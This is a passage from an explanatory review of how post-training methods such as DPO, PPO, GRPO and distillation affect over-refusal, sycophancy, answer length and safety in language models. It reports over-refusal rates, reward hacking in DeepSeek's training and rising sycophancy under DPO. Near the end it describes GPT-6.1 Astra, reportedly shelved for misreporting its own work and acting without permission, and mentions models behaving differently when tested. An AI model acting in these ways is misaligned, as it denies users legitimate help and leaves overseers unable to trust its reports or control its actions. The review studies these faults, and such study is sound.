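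The ordinary instructions in this experiment came from Alpaca, as did those in Nguyen and colleagues' SFT runs, which may explain why 16,000 harmless examples did not prevent over-refusal in those runs. Deeper refusals don't prevent it either. When Xue and colleagues applied a version of Qi and colleagues' recovery training to Llama 2 with the Alpaca instructions, over-refusal rose from 14% to 57%. With matched prompts instead, it was 22%.

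These results suggest that data, including reasoning data, influence refusals most. Changing only the SFT data moved over-refusal by 61 points in Xue and colleagues' experiment and by 17 to 38 points in Nguyen and colleagues'. The algorithm has the next largest influence, and its effect is greatest when the data are poor. Replacing SFT with PPO lowered over-refusal by 55 points with ordinary instructions but by only 12 with matched prompts. ORPO's low compliance with harmful requests is the strongest evidence that the algorithm has a larger effect, but its training data also differed.

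Changing the reward has had a smaller effect so far, though researchers have tested it over a narrower range. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with GRPO. They suspected that models over-refuse because their reasoning only justifies a decision they have already made. So on harmful prompts they rewarded the model for exploring harmful interpretations in its reasoning, and separately for giving a safe final answer. The idea is that considering both the harmful and harmless meanings of a request helps the model tell which one applies.

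Training became unstable when Kim and Kumar added the two rewards together and applied the sum to every token. The reasoning kept growing more harmful after the answers were already safe, and answers to harmless prompts became less helpful. When they left out answers that already had the top safety score, the harmful exploration faded instead. Training became stable only when they applied one reward to the reasoning tokens and the other to the answer tokens. Even then, the model's behavior varied between checkpoints, so they averaged the weights of four runs and did the same for the models they compared it with.

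With the same data and starting model, rewarding only safe answers gave a combined safety and compliance score of 0.892, the summed rewards gave 0.910, and the separated rewards gave 0.930. The score is a quadratic mean, which slightly favors uneven results. A model with 1.0 on safety and 0.8 on compliance would score 0.906, while one with 0.9 on both would score 0.900, so differences of a few hundredths are weak evidence of a better balance.

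The separated rewards also helped the model recover when its reasoning had already turned harmful. In those cases, its final answers had average safety scores of 0.90 and 0.82 on two test sets, compared with 0.87 and 0.77 for the model rewarded only for safe answers. Qwen3-32B, which is about 20 times larger but did not have this training, scored 0.75 and 0.66.

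## What developers choose and report

Most of the comparisons so far come from researchers who changed one part of training and held the rest fixed. Developers who release models have deadlines, combine several methods, and usually publish only the recipe that worked. The measured comparisons in their technical reports deserve more weight than the general impressions and the reasons given without data.

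### Llama 3 and Tülu 3

According to RLHF Book's *Lecture 6*, most "aligned" open models had only gone through SFT when DPO appeared in 2023. The lecture also describes a "fierce debate" over whether to use DPO or reinforcement learning. Meta chose DPO for Llama 3 the following year, and its choice was influential because the company could afford either. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) states that DPO needed less compute than PPO for large models and performed better, especially on IFEval. The paper gives no figures for this comparison, so readers cannot tell how large the difference was or how well Meta had tuned PPO.

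To make DPO more stable, Meta also left formatting tokens, including the one that ends an answer, out of the loss. Including them could make the model repeat itself at the end of an answer or stop abruptly. Meta hypothesized that this happens because the tokens appear in both the chosen and the rejected answer, so the loss pushes their probability both up and down. Lai and colleagues later measured a similar fault in their therapy model. For safety training, Meta found that pairs of very different answers worked especially well, which fits Razin and colleagues' finding that pairs of near-identical refusals can do harm. Meta published no ablation for either observation, but the later experiments make both more credible.

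The Tülu 3 report compares PPO and DPO using the same starting model and preference data. PPO's average score was slightly lower than DPO's. PPO took about 28 hours on two machines and DPO about 4 hours on one, a 14-fold difference in machine time. The team had not tuned PPO thoroughly and acknowledged that more tuning might have raised its score. It chose DPO for preference training because it needed less compute, and used PPO only for the final stage, which trained on tasks with checkable answers. This is good evidence that DPO takes less compute, but the small difference in scores is weak evidence of which method produces a better assistant.

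The published scores for the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model also show why one kind of score isn't enough. After DPO, the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 12.4% to 33.5%, but the average over six safety tests fell from 93.1 to 87.2. The safety average fell again, to 85.5, after reinforcement learning. In *Q&A 3*, a session of the course that accompanies the textbook, Lambert recalls that this last stage was very good at changing behavior selectively, for example by teaching math without harming other abilities. The 1.7-point safety loss is small enough to fit that impression, but it suggests that the stage was not perfectly selective. Each stage also used different data, so the scores don't show whether the algorithms caused the losses.

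### Llama 4 and OLMo 3

Meta's announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), describes a change in post-training to a short SFT stage, then online reinforcement learning, then a short DPO stage. Meta said that SFT and DPO can constrain a model too much, so that it explores less during reinforcement learning and ends up worse at reasoning, coding and math. It removed more than half of the SFT data because other Llama models had labeled it easy. The final DPO stage was meant to fix remaining problems with answer quality.

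The announcement includes no ablation of this order. Meta did report that Llama 4 declined fewer than 2% of prompts on debated political and social topics, compared with 7% for Llama 3.3. The data, the architecture and the order of training all changed between the two models, so the improvement can't be credited to reinforcement learning.

Llama 4 also shows how a preference score can mislead. Meta announced a high Chatbot Arena score for an experimental chat version of the Maverick model, which tended to write long answers full of emojis. The version Meta released ranked far lower. *The Smol Training Playbook*, Hugging Face's account of how it trained SmolLM3, warns that public voting favors sycophancy and flowery language over usefulness. A developer who chose a training method by such votes could select for those faults.

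OLMo 3's developers gave more evidence for their choices. Further SFT on the chosen answers in their preference data lowered the reasoning model's average score, while DPO on pairs of strong and weak answers raised it. DPO also gave reinforcement learning a better starting point than SFT alone. These ablations are evidence that DPO improves capability, and the developers also measured answer length. Blank and colleagues, an outside group, first found that sycophancy rose during the DPO stage of the 7-billion-parameter assistant when they tested the published checkpoints.

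### SmolLM3

Hugging Face explains its decisions more candidly than most developers. Its team trained SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, with DPO-style methods and skipped reinforcement learning "mostly due to time constraints" and because the model already did well for its size. The choice therefore doesn't show that the team found the cheaper method better. Hugging Face's playbook also describes DPO as stable in practice and PPO and GRPO as notoriously tricky to implement, but these are general reasons, not results from SmolLM3.

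The team did run an ablation to choose the loss function, comparing several losses after one pass over preference data for following instructions. APO-Zero, the DPO variant that Blank and colleagues also tested, raised IFEval accuracy by 15 to 20 percentage points over the SFT model. It also had the best overall results on tests unrelated to the training data, so the team adopted it.

DPO was more sensitive to its settings than its description as stable might suggest. Hugging Face tried learning rates from about half the SFT rate to a two-hundredth of it. For answers with extended reasoning, performance got worse above about a tenth of the SFT rate. Varying the number of preference pairs between 2,000 and 340,000 had less effect, although extended reasoning got somewhat worse above 100,000 pairs.

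The team also varied $\beta$ from 0.01 to 0.99 and got the best results at 0.1. Lower values left the model worse than it had been after SFT. Hugging Face concludes that matching the preference data matters more than staying close to the reference model, but it describes the effect of $\beta$ backward. In the standard loss, a lower $\beta$ allows more movement away from the reference model. The results therefore suggest that the model got worse because it moved too far from the reference model, which fits the evidence on over-optimization.

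None of these experiments measured sycophancy or refusals. The nine benchmarks covered mathematics, programming, science, instruction following, tool use and similar skills. One of them, MixEval Hard, is listed under "Alignment", but it consists of questions with known answers and does not test whether a model gives in to a user. The omission matters because part of SmolLM3's preference data came from the same two Qwen3 teachers as OLMo 3's. Yang and colleagues later found no increase in SmolLM3's sycophancy during preference training, but their rebuttals were more forceful than the bare objections that exposed the rise in OLMo 3, so it is still unclear whether preference training made SmolLM3 more sycophantic.

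Hugging Face did measure length when it returned to reinforcement learning after releasing SmolLM3. The model has a concise mode, with a median answer length of about 2,000 tokens on competition math problems, and an extended reasoning mode, with a median of about 16,000. When the team trained the concise mode with GRPO on math problems, the reward and accuracy rose, but the model in effect learned to use extended reasoning in that mode too. Its answers grew much longer and filled up with phrases such as "Wait, let me double-check".

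GRPO needed a penalty on answers near a length limit, similar to the one Liu, Yin and colleagues used, to keep this model's answers short. The team tried limits from 1,500 to 4,000 tokens and found the best compromise between 2,500 and 3,000. In that range, GRPO nearly doubled APO-Zero's accuracy on the AIME 2025 math test, though it takes more compute. Training both modes together has so far been unstable, partly because each needs its own limit.

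In its general advice on post-training, the playbook describes online DPO as more stable than reinforcement learning, but it reports no experiment for this claim. Lanchantin and colleagues found that online DPO often diverged suddenly.

### DeepSeek, Qwen, Moonshot and Nvidia

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains why one developer with ample computing power preferred GRPO to PPO. In a test on math problems, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at a common default setting, but nearly matched it after DeepSeek tuned how PPO estimates advantages. The test supports the view that PPO is harder to tune, but not that it leads to worse results. DeepSeek also suggested that PPO's token-by-token KL penalty discourages long answers, because every extra token can add to the total penalty. DeepSeek considered this a disadvantage for a reasoning model, though a developer trying to avoid padding might want it.

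DeepSeek also measured some side effects. It used a preference reward only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final reinforcement learning stage, because longer training on that reward led to reward hacking. R1 scored lower than the earlier DeepSeek-V3 on a Chinese test of factual knowledge, mainly because safety training had made it refuse some questions. So a pipeline built around reinforcement learning can also cause over-refusal.

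For Qwen3, Alibaba trained the largest models with two SFT stages and two reinforcement learning stages, then distilled them into the smaller ones. It supports this choice with a comparison, also cited by Thinking Machines Lab, in which on-policy distillation beat further reinforcement learning on a math competition with about a tenth of the compute. Hugging Face reproduces the fuller results, in which distillation scored higher on all six benchmarks. These benchmarks measure knowledge or skill, so the results are a good reason to use distillation for small reasoning models, but they don't show whether the distilled model became more or less agreeable than the one trained with reinforcement learning.

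Moonshot built rules about style into its reward. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes reinforcement learning in which the model also graded answers against written criteria. One criterion ruled out opening with praise for the user or the question, and another ruled out explaining why one's own answer is good. Moonshot acknowledged that the criteria might favor confident answers even when a question is ambiguous. This concern is plausible but unmeasured, since the report gives no test of flattery or overconfidence with and without these rules. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) reports that alternating between training with and without a token limit shortened answers by 25% to 30% with almost no loss in performance.

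By 2026, most pipelines no longer reflect a simple choice between cheap and expensive methods. Nvidia's *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) trains a model with reinforcement learning in one domain after another. It then uses on-policy distillation, the cheaper method, during this process to recover skills that later stages have damaged, with the best intermediate model in each domain as the teacher. Developers have not settled on the details of distillation. *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation* (2026) argues that training on stored answers from the student is often better than generating new ones throughout training.

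Lambert lists Open-Reasoner-Zero, Mistral's Magistral and Skywork OR-1 among the projects that dropped the KL penalty in reinforcement learning with checkable answers. The penalty discourages a model from moving away from its reference model, so two projects that both report using GRPO may allow very different amounts of movement.

### Why the reports cannot settle the question

The table shows which behaviors developers measured in any form, including outside their comparisons of methods.

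| Model | Answer length | Sycophancy | Refusals or safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | No | No | Yes |
| Tülu 3 | Only as a correction to win rates | No | Yes |
| Llama 4 | No | No | Yes, on debated topics |
| OLMo 3 | Yes | No | Yes |
| SmolLM3 | Yes, after release | No | No |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Kimi K2 | Limited during training | No | Yes |

Sycophancy is the clearest gap in what developers report. An assistant that drops a correct answer when a user objects may still do well on every benchmark in their reports. Developers usually notice length because longer answers cost more to generate, and they test refusals because harmful answers can cause a scandal. But readers can't tell from a finished model's safety score which stage of training produced its refusals.

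Comparisons between developers would be unfair even with complete measurements. A company that can run large-scale reinforcement learning usually has better preference data, stronger reward models and more testers. Suppose that good data and testing reduce sycophancy by 10 points, and that large-scale reinforcement learning itself increases it by 2. If only well-funded developers use this method, their models will be 8 points less sycophantic than other developers' models, and the method will appear to reduce sycophancy.

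Llama 3 is a useful exception because Meta had the resources for PPO and still chose DPO. But its success can't show that DPO is harmless, since Meta's data and testing may have compensated for any weakness. Comparing models from the same company raises similar problems. Qwen3's small models differ from the large ones in size as well as training method, and they were distilled from the large models, so their behavior depends on both methods.

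Testing can also distort the comparison in the other direction, because developers who look harder for faults find more of them. A company that publishes a careful evaluation may appear to have a worse model than one that tested only math and coding. Hugging Face admits that it began training before many of its evaluations were ready, and one became available only a few days before release. Informal conversations with the model still revealed a bug that had deleted every system message from the training data. An earlier small model from the company had answered "How are you?" with equations. Both faults came from the data, and benchmark scores had not revealed them.

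Reports also leave out most failed runs. A developer that tries a difficult method, gives up and releases a model trained another way may never report the attempt, and if the method succeeds, readers see only its best result. Hugging Face almost never uses a different base model for its post-training ablations because behavior depends too much on the model. For the same reason, one developer's findings shouldn't be assumed to apply to another's models.

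### GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model more capable than its predecessors, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to introduce the model in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, in October. The decision followed concerns that researchers raised during internal testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), which draws on the Wall Street Journal's account.

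*OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) describes a model that was better than earlier ones at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. She said it was also more likely to go ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools or services when this might be unsafe. Neither fault would necessarily lower a score for completing tasks, and acting without permission might raise it.

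OpenAI checks for this kind of behavior separately. Its safety overview for the predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, describes an alignment evaluation that can block a model even from internal use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, also treats research, internal use and public release as separate stages, each with its own safeguards. A model can therefore finish training, score well on difficult tasks and still fail a later check.

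OpenAI has not said publicly what caused GPT-6.1 Astra's faults or which method it used to train the model. The reported problems are with the model's behavior rather than a collapse during training, but this doesn't show that training was stable or that any particular algorithm was responsible. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes changes ranging from the pretraining data to the grading used in reinforcement learning, so that model's improvements can't be credited to a single method either.

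OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), published on December 3, describes how the company tests for such faults. OpenAI combines fixed tests with monitoring during training and use, and with audits in which testers try to provoke bad behavior. The document also discusses the limits of each approach, including the possibility that a model recognizes a test and behaves differently because of it.
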